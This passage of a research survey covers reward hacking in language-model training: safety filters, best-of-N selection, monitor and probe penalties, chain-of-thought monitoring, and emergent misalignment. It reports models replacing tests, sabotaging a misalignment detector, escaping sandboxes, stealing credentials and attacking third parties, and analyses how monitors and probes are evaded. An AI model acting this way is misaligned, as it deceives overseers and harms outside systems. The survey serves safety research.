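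The measured effect is much smaller than the theory allows. A 256-fold increase in search raised safety hacking by about four percentage points with Beaver and Llama Guard. With ShieldGemma, when both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, the best unsafe answer beat the best safe one only 35% of the time. All the prompts were adversarial, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. GPT-5-mini's combined ratings of the returned answers' safety and usefulness fell as N grew under Beaver, which gives some independent support for the effect.

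### Limiting how far selection can go

The proposed repair, *coverage control*, stops the procedure from concentrating too heavily on a few answers. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter. Let $C$ measure concentration: for each answer the procedure returns, take how many times likelier it has become than in the filtered distribution, and average. Choosing at random among the passing answers gives $C=1$. For any procedure,

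$$\big|P(\text{unsafe})-\kappa\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

If 1% of passing answers are unsafe and $C$ is 2, the unsafe share of the output can't exceed 11%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 passing answers raises $C$ to about 50 and the cap to 71%. If a procedure holds $C$ fixed, the cap stays the same no matter how many answers it draws.

The method that Wachi and colleagues build on this, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, clips the reward to a fixed range and draws at random from the passing answers. Above a cutoff, an answer's chance of being drawn rises linearly with its clipped reward. In the simulation's main setting, no answer could become more than five times as likely as in the filtered distribution, and safety hacking stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% up to 8,192 draws. With a much weaker restraint, safety hacking reached 15%.

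Coverage control can't remove contamination. Even at $C=1$, the system returns unsafe answers at rate $\kappa$, because the method can't identify which of the passing answers are unsafe. It therefore weakens the reward model's ranking even when that ranking favors safe answers. With Skywork and 256 draws, coverage control returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score. A developer choosing between the two would need to know whether the reward model favors unsafe answers that pass the filter.

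Reducing contamination requires a better filter, and adding a second one may help less than expected. Lee and colleagues ran other classifiers on the 30 harmful answers that the safety judge Jev had confidently passed. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3. Requiring 99% confidence from Jev instead of 93% cut its confident misses from 11.2% of harmful answers to 1.9%, but left 63% of all answers for another judge to decide.

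### Subtracting a calibrated cost

A system can also penalize harmful answers rather than discard them. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each answer as $r-\lambda c$, its reward minus a weighted cost for harm, and return the answer with the highest score. Their method, LARA, takes the learned cost and the limit on average cost from Safe RLHF, but it never retrains the model that answers.

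To find $\lambda$, LARA collects answers from the finished model, 20 for each of 2,000 prompts in the experiments. For any candidate $\lambda$, it reweights these answers by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ to approximate the policy that KL-penalized training would produce. It then computes their average cost under the new weights. This average never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the cost limit.

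With Llama-3.2-3B and 20 draws, the average cost without any penalty was about −3.5. Meeting a limit of −4 required a $\lambda$ of 0.6, a limit of −4.25 required 1.7, and a limit of −4.5 required 17. No penalty was large enough to meet a limit of −5. Selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, so past a certain point there is no safer answer to choose. These costs are also a poor measure of actual rates of harm, because the cost model learned from rankings alone and its zero point is arbitrary.

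LARA can avoid some harmful choices that a filter would allow when the cost model is wrong. Suppose that a safe answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −5, and a harmful one has a reward of 3 and a cost that the model wrongly puts at −1. A filter that accepts costs below zero passes both, and the harmful answer wins on reward. With $\lambda=0.6$, LARA scores the safe answer 5 and the harmful one 3.6. But if the cost model also gives the harmful answer −5, that answer scores 6 and wins. Best-of-N selection with LARA therefore favors answers with underestimated costs as well as overestimated rewards, while a pass/fail filter gives no bonus for passing by a wide margin.

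When learned reward and cost models rated answers to 1,024 prompts, LARA with 20 draws beat SafeDPO on helpfulness and was competitive on harmlessness, while Safe RLHF did best overall. However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed whether $\lambda$ was 0, the calibrated 0.6 or an excessive 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That may be right, but it is also possible that selection lowered the learned cost without making the answers noticeably less harmful. Only human labels could settle the question.

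### When the policy itself changes

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N selection and KL-constrained training become asymptotically equivalent, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In training, lowering the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ has a similar effect to raising N. If 1% of the answers that pass a filter are unsafe and each scores 2 points above the safe ones, then by the exponential formula for KL-penalized training, the unsafe share grows to 7% when $\beta=1$, 36% when $\beta=0.5$ and over 99% when $\beta=0.2$.

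The effect of selection can also compound over training, since each round starts from the policy that the last one produced. For example, a developer might draw four answers, keep the highest-scoring one that passes the safety filter, and train the model to produce each answer as often as it appears among those kept. If every answer passes and the 1% that are unsafe outscore all the others, the unsafe share rises to 4% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. Four rounds of this have the same effect as selecting once from 256 answers.

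Some developers build training data by filtering. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents that use software tools on their own successful runs, and keeps a run only if a rule-based gate would not have denied any of its tool calls. If the gate misses a harmful call, that call goes into the training data as an example to imitate.

But training can also reduce contamination, which use-time selection can't do. A policy that earns reward for safety may stop producing harmful answers, including some that the judge would have missed. Lee and colleagues tracked this in 11 runs that used Jev's probability of harm as a graded reward. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. As a share of the remaining harm, it mostly rose, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. A developer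 who watched only that share would have concluded that the policy was learning to evade the judge.

A yes/no verdict from Jev is closer to a filter. When that verdict was the reward, the harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where a second reference judge found no significant change. The runs show that contamination can grow during training, but they gave no reward for helpfulness on harmful prompts, so they don't test whether a task reward amplifies it as Beaver did.

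The clearest evidence that a policy can learn to trigger a checker's mistakes comes from arithmetic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Their final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for models trained with an accurate checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). When the checker accepted "Certainly" instead, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, because a model can write that word and still do the sum.

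The checker's average accuracy was again a poor guide to how training would turn out. The "python" loophole let through very few wrong answers at first, because the models rarely used the word. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting near misses on both sides of the right answer only limited accuracy, while accepting them on just one side caused a collapse, even though the checker made strictly fewer errors.

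A policy must produce the trigger before training can reinforce it. In these experiments, the damage depended on how often the trigger appeared initially and how much extra reward it brought. The models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Selecting answers at use time has a similar limit, since a one-in-a-million answer is unlikely to appear among 256 samples.

A filter may also get worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker of mathematical answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. A developer who measures contamination before training could therefore badly underestimate its level at the end of training, though Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

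## Penalties from a judge or probe during training

Filtering answers at use time doesn't change what the model has learned, so a developer who wants the model to stop cheating can run the checker during training instead. A second model reads each answer, and those that look like cheating lose some of their reward. This monitor checks for reward hacking in general, unlike a judge that scores harmful content, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which loophole the policy will find.

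In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this design on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. They built three training environments, each with a loophole that the model discovers without prompting.

| Environment | What earns reward | What the model learns to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the test function with its own |
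| Medical chat | 1.0 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agree with patients who are mistaken |
| Biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted double | Invent facts |

The experiments compared two kinds of monitor, a judge and a probe. The judge was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the policy. It was given a general description of reward hacking and the grading process, but wasn't told about the loophole. The probe was a small classifier that read the policy's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The probe for the coding task was trained on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. When either monitor's score crossed a threshold, the answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earns, which is 3.0 in the coding task.

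Wong and colleagues ran every set-up ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

In the coding task, the model exploited the loophole in all ten runs without a monitor and in most runs with a judge or probe. After training against the judge, it solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before training but far fewer than when the loophole was closed. After training against the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

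### Judges that make random mistakes

To find out why the monitors failed, Wong and colleagues simulated judges by taking the correct verdicts on which answers were cheating and randomly flipping some until 90%, 70% or 50% were right. The simulated judges at 90% and 70% matched or beat realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at letting the model improve.

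Part of the explanation is how much cheating pays. A successful cheat earns 3.5, and a judge that is right 90% of the time takes back 3.0 in nine cases out of ten:

$$3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8$$

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling. It also passes the tests about 35% of the time at the point where hacking usually takes off, and the judge wrongly penalizes it 10% of the time:

$$0.5+0.35\times 3-0.1\times 3=1.25$$

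Honest work therefore earns more reward on average against this judge. If the judge errs equally often on honest and cheating answers, the two earn the same at an accuracy of 82.5%, and cheating earns more below that. The same calculation works for the realistic monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Cheating caught | Honest answers flagged | Value of cheating | Value of an honest attempt |
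|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | **1.25** |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | **1.40** | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | **1.48** | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | **1.97** | 1.26 |

The judge's 86% accuracy is misleading because it comes largely from how rarely the judge flags honest answers. The judge missed a third of the cheating, so a random judge that misses only a tenth has an advantage unrelated to its randomness. The probe missed about half, so cheating was the best response even before the policy had learned anything about the probe.

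The 70% judge is a better comparison. It catches about as much cheating as the realistic judge but makes more than eight times as many false accusations. Based on these figures, it should have encouraged more hacking, but it did at least as well as the realistic judge.

This is probably because the judge's mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem cheat and the judge misses five. Those five score highest, so training makes similar answers more likely. If the misses are random, no shared feature distinguishes the five from the other eleven, and the effects cancel out over many batches. If the judge has a blind spot, the five share the feature that triggers it, and every batch pushes the policy in the same direction. This matches what Egashira and colleagues found with faulty arithmetic checkers.

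A realistic judge also gets worse during training. In the three runs Wong and colleagues examined for this, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Cheating and honest work were almost equally valuable at the start, so even a small fall would have made cheating worth more. If the judge caught only 40% of the cheating, a cheat would be worth 2.3, compared with about 1.45 for an honest attempt.

Replacing the judge afterwards doesn't undo this. Three other judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same runs. They presumably share many of the first judge's weaknesses, so auditing a finished model with a different judge may be a much less independent check than it seems.

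Random errors can't be used as a practical method because simulating them requires knowing which answers are cheating. They do show that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how it will perform. Before training, GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, caught 67.0% of the cheating and Qwen3-235B caught 67.3%. But the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3-235B. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend stronger judges, but note that they tested only a few. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

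### When the probe itself stops working

Training changes the network that a probe reads, so a probe can fail in a way that a judge can't. To distinguish this failure from the probe's existing mistakes, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the same answers with activations from both the trained model and the original. If both sets of activations get a low score, the probe was already making that mistake. If only the trained model's do, its internal representations have moved away from what the probe detects.

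In the probe runs, the model first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Its representations shifted only after hacking had become common. A developer who examined only the finished model would see both effects but not their order. The penalty was an ordinary reduction in reward, with no direct access to the probe's workings. Previous researchers had not found that such a penalty was enough to cause the shift.

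Wong and colleagues trained a better-informed probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had hacked. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model did not hack and its representations did not shift. On seven new orderings of the data, the probe again suppressed hacking, but the representations shifted about as far as they had with the original probe. Few developers could afford to train a large model several times just to build a probe for one specific run.

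The most worrying result comes from a single run with a very sensitive probe. The model never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of answers at first and almost none by the end. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known examples of cheating, the share it caught had also fallen, from 89% to 48%, and nothing in the model's answers would have revealed this.

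### How strongly to intervene

If the penalty is too weak, cheating still earns more than honest work. If the penalty in the coding task were 1.5 instead of 3.0, even a judge that caught every cheat and never flagged honest work would leave cheating worth 2.0 and an honest attempt worth 1.55. With a penalty of 6.0 and the probe's original error rates, cheating would be worth 0.44 and honest work 0.97. Likewise, in the experiments, light or infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking at all, and hacking became rarer as the penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward.

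Stronger penalties also gave the model more reason to change what the probe could detect, though that correlation was much weaker (−0.24, compared with −0.65 for hacking). The harshest version doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems. Worthless answers that avoided the penalty scored higher than failed attempts that incurred it, much as refusal can be the safest choice under a harm penalty.

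Wong and colleagues also tried *screening*, in which training ignores a flagged answer instead of penalizing it. Screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in representations. A penalty makes a flagged answer score worse than an otherwise identical answer that passes, and removing the flagged answer probably removes that comparison. The model could still exploit mistakes the probe already made, though, and screening had no benefit with a judge.

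Screening failed in four runs out of ten even when its labels were perfect. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as hacking only if it replaced the test function and also failed to solve the problem, so screening left in answers that replaced the tests but happened to be correct. Those answers earned full reward with no penalty, which reinforced replacing the tests, and the behaviour spread to problems the model couldn't solve. The paper therefore recommends combining screening with a low threshold, which also catches correct answers that replace the tests but raises many false alarms.

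Easier training problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. With no monitor, every run hacked when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, but only 60% of runs hacked when it could initially solve 49%. Among the runs that hacked, those trained on easier problems started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easy set changed almost nothing, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

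The normalisation in GRPO suggests why. If 20% of the answers to a problem already earn full reward, another answer that earns it by cheating has an advantage of about 2. If 49% do, the advantage is about 1, so training reinforces a rare cheat about half as strongly. Without a monitor, cheating is still the best response, but the policy is less likely to learn it. With a monitor, easier problems also strengthen the incentive to be honest. At a success rate of 49%, a judge with random errors needs to be right only about 76% of the time, instead of 82.5%, for honesty to earn more expected reward than cheating.

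### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties.

In the medical task, half of the patients suggest a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one. A right answer earns 1.0 and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so a model that always agrees could average as much as 0.75. Wong and colleagues call agreeing a suboptimal strategy because a right answer earns twice as much, but a model that can answer only a quarter of these questions correctly by itself does far better by agreeing.

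The original probe didn't reduce this behaviour, and the original judge reduced it somewhat. The improved versions lowered the rate by 22.4 and 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. At its new threshold, the probe caught 75% of the hacking answers in a test set, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of the acceptable ones, which meant discarding usable data. Performance still fell by only 1.2 points.

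The gap between the judge and the probe was wider on the biographies. Neither original monitor helped, but the improved judge eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. Before training, the improved probe had caught 68% of the hacking answers in its test data, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking increased during training.

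The improved judge eliminated the hack, but closing the loophole by correcting the double weight on detail made the biographies more accurate. The accuracy score, which is the share of claims that a reference article supports, was 0.23 before training and 0.11 after training with no monitor. It reached 0.32 with the improved judge and 0.49 with the loophole closed.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and loopholes that the researchers already understood. They used examples of the hack to set some thresholds, which a developer facing an unknown loophole couldn't do. Wong and colleagues stress that no intervention fully removed hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for a well-designed environment.

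### Keeping the signal out of the reward

Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning first in all of these experiments. Larger models usually write a *chain of thought* (CoT), step-by-step text before the answer, which a monitor can also read. Earlier research found that policies penalized for what their reasoning revealed could keep misbehaving while hiding it. Some developers therefore let a monitor read the reasoning but keep its verdict out of the reward.

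*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that because training rewards a model for outputs that don't look like misbehaviour, an intention to misbehave may disappear from the outputs. The intention may still be visible in the model's reasoning if nothing rewards or penalizes that reasoning. The paper cautions that written reasoning doesn't capture everything that determines a model's behaviour.

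OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes guidelines for the structured safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should penalize models for exploiting their test environments. Another is that graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, which means they could not penalize it.

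A monitor that is kept out of the reward is used to alert people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, in which classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

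OpenAI tested the monitoring system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, so this was a fairly easy test. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

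This approach has several drawbacks. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements, which include evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow the release of new models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

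The biggest drawback of leaving the monitor out of the reward is that training doesn't correct the problems it finds. If a model's reasoning reveals a cheat that its output conceals, the cheat still earns full reward and becomes more likely. Somebody has to notice the alert, then fix the environment or discard the run. A developer who keeps discarding runs until one raises no alerts is also selecting for models that evade the monitor, although a few such choices exert far less selection pressure than thousands of training updates.

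Keeping reasoning away from graders is also difficult. OpenAI discovered that graders could read the chain of thought in part of the training of several recent models, including 1.5% of the affected training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's findings, adds that Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of episodes for three of its models.

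OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. But averages can miss a rare and important change. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the episodes with exposed reasoning, and the grader marked down only those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without noticeably changing either measurement. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind at roughly 3%.

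Even perfectly hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers alone can also change the reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this effect matters more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales didn't appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. That is reassuring about typical behaviour, but an overall measure could again miss a change confined to rare cases.

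A developer can also penalize one signal and keep another out of training to use as an alarm. In the coding experiments, the shift in representations was concentrated around the layer that the penalized probe read. Probes on more distant layers lost little or no performance, so they might still have worked as alarms, but Wong and colleagues didn't test them in that role. They would also have shared any mistakes that the penalized probe made from the beginning.

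## Safety training on some tasks and task reward on others

A monitor can reduce cheating only on the tasks where a developer runs it, and much of the data used to train a chatbot has no safety signal. On chat prompts, human raters or a reward model mark down harmful answers. On coding and agent tasks, where the model runs commands and uses tools, an automatic grader often checks only whether the job got done, such as whether the code passes its tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes one common account of misalignment, in which chat training makes a model better behaved, training on graded tasks makes it worse behaved, and the result depends on how the two interact.

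### What the split rewards

Let $q$ be the share of training prompts that are chat. With $h$ for helpfulness, $s$ for the safety score, $w$ for its weight and $t$ for success on an agent task, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{chat}}(h+w\,s)\;+\;(1-q)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}(t)$$

The training objective includes safety only in its chat term. If the policy can tell chat prompts from agent tasks, it can maximize each term separately, and it scores highest by behaving well in chat and succeeding by any means on agent tasks.

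Suppose half the prompts are chat, where a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. The other half are coding problems, where honest work passes the tests 35% of the time and a hack always passes.

| Policy | Chat reward | Coding reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in chat, honest in coding | 1 | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| Safe in chat, hacks in coding | 1 | 1 | **1.0** |
| Harmful in chat, hacks in coding | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

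Making the chat reward ten times larger raises the first two averages to 5.175 and 5.5, but the gap between them stays at 0.325. A developer who responds to cheating on agent tasks by training harder on chat safety is therefore changing a term that doesn't affect the gap.

Chat training would help if the policy couldn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, because it would then have to be careful everywhere or reckless everywhere, and being careful would score higher (0.675 versus 0.5). Real models use the same parameters for every task, so some good conduct may carry over from chat to coding, and some cheating from coding to chat. The formula doesn't measure how much carries over, and it doesn't predict behaviour that earns nothing on either kind of task.

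### Anthropic's 2025 study

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this kind of carry-over in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Both studies used the same three hacks: exiting the program before any test runs, returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects, and altering the testing tool so that it reports a pass.

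Other bad behaviour appeared at the point in training when the model learned to cheat, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and sabotaged research. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

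This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour in unrelated settings. The split in rewards doesn't explain it, because training rewarded the model for hacking a test but not for weakening a safety tool.

Anthropic then tried to correct the model with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Decoder reports that the model began to look aligned in chat but remained misaligned on programming tasks. This is the policy in the second row of the table, but the misconduct on programming tasks was more serious because it went beyond passing tests.

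*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and examples of the assistant supplying insecure code without warning. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates for Python-string answers were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

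Training on the code first and on chat afterwards didn't solve the problem either. After 10,000 chat examples, the models still showed misalignment when prompts contained the coding cue. A developer who tested them only with ordinary questions would have approved nearly all of them.

### Three remedies

Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing reward hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable.

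Preventing hacks changes the agent term itself. If hacking in the example above passed the tests less than 35% of the time, honest work would earn more. The developer can close the loophole or penalize the cheating, but has to find the hack first. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

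Developers can make safety training more diverse by giving some agent tasks a safety score too. How much this helps depends on how well the score measures good conduct. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Xataka, the model learned to add more and more warnings and caveats because they raised its score, and Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. Adding a safety signal to more tasks gives a policy more places to game it.

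The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the reward and the loophole unchanged. The developer adds a line to the model's standing instructions telling it, in effect, that cheating is allowed on this task. Hacking then no longer conflicts with being a well-behaved assistant, so learning to hack needn't make the model worse in other ways. Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment* reports a 75–90% reduction in final misalignment, with hacking rates still above 99%. A model that would otherwise have misbehaved in 40% of tests would then misbehave in 4–10% of them.

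Strict warnings against hacking produced much more misalignment than prompts that encouraged it. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in Claude's training as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect. It can only be a backstop, because a model that hacks 99% of the time hasn't learned to do the task.

Inoculation may also hide some of the misalignment it appears to remove. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions, but that the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, as could harmless prompts with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to how Anthropic uses the method. These experiments trained models on examples instead of rewards, so they show a risk for Anthropic's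 version but don't measure it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Golechha, Black and Bloom used two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data and checkpoints are public, and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. They described the hacks either in the prompt or in about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, on which they first trained the models.

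With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. Misalignment was much less consistent. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. One Olmo 7B model that had learned from the documents framed the colleague 65% of the time, while another with a different random seed did so 39% of the time. On general questions like those Dubiński and colleagues used, the Olmo models trained this way gave misaligned answers at most 3.5% of the time.

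None of these models had later safety training on chat, so a gap between how models answer questions and how they act in agent tasks can appear without it. But the questions may be a weak test for smaller models. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B directly on insecure code, its answers to the questions didn't get much worse either.

Their test of inoculation prompting gave unclear results. Models trained with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment on two of the agent tests. But the researchers used only one 7B model, with a KL penalty that they suspect lowers misalignment, so the result is weak evidence against Anthropic's.

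Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed, and described the possible hacks in the prompt. They did five runs with different prompts permitting the hacks and five without permission. As in Anthropic's results, models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but inoculated models scored about the same as models that never hacked.

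They also tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, though, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without this preparation. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's answers about cheating in chat are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

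Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment after training GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, another large open model, by reinforcement learning alone. They never told the models that hacks existed, but the models discovered many. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and once it replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, with one exception. Kimi sometimes failed one of the tests, both before and after training.

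Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models that reward hacking was terrible and evil while continuing to reward it. Hacking dropped briefly, then returned, and the misalignment scores hardly changed. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that strict warnings make misalignment worse.

| Experiment | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Broad misalignment after hacking | Inoculation prompting |
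|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt, documents or both | Uneven, mostly on two agent tests | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Prompt or documents | Yes | Worked |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS, Kimi K2.5 | **Found them in training** | Almost none | Tested only the reverse |

Yudelson and Ivanov made GPT-OSS and Kimi broadly misaligned by training them on examples of insecure code, so neither model is immune. They suggest that documents about hacking may lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. The table loosely fits that idea, since the models that became misaligned had all been given information about the hacks in some form. But Yudelson and Ivanov also used more varied environments, and they acknowledge that they may not have trained long enough.

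### A model trained to hack

Anthropic studied the question again with a much stronger model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-sized Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They call the model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible proxy for what training would have produced without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect hacking.

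When a test had a clear grader, Hacker-Opus tried very hard to score well, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

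The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful route to a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, which were among the most alarming behaviours in the 2025 study. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but that Anthropic could get it to comply by saying it would be graded and making a grader visible.

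Explicit limits did little to restrain Hacker-Opus. In one simulation, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that targets outside the test were out of scope. It described third-party infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked whether Hugging Face was real, found that it appeared to be, and attacked it.

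The same model had never made an unauthorized attack before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the successful hacks from the effect of a long period in which only success counted. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor" for recent real incidents, which seems about right.

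Ordinary audits would probably have missed the problem. One of the researchers' main lessons was that Hacker-Opus's misalignment is hard to detect with normal behavioural tests. If most safety tests look like chat, they measure the policy in the setting where training already rewards good behaviour.

### Tracking the grader or uneven habits

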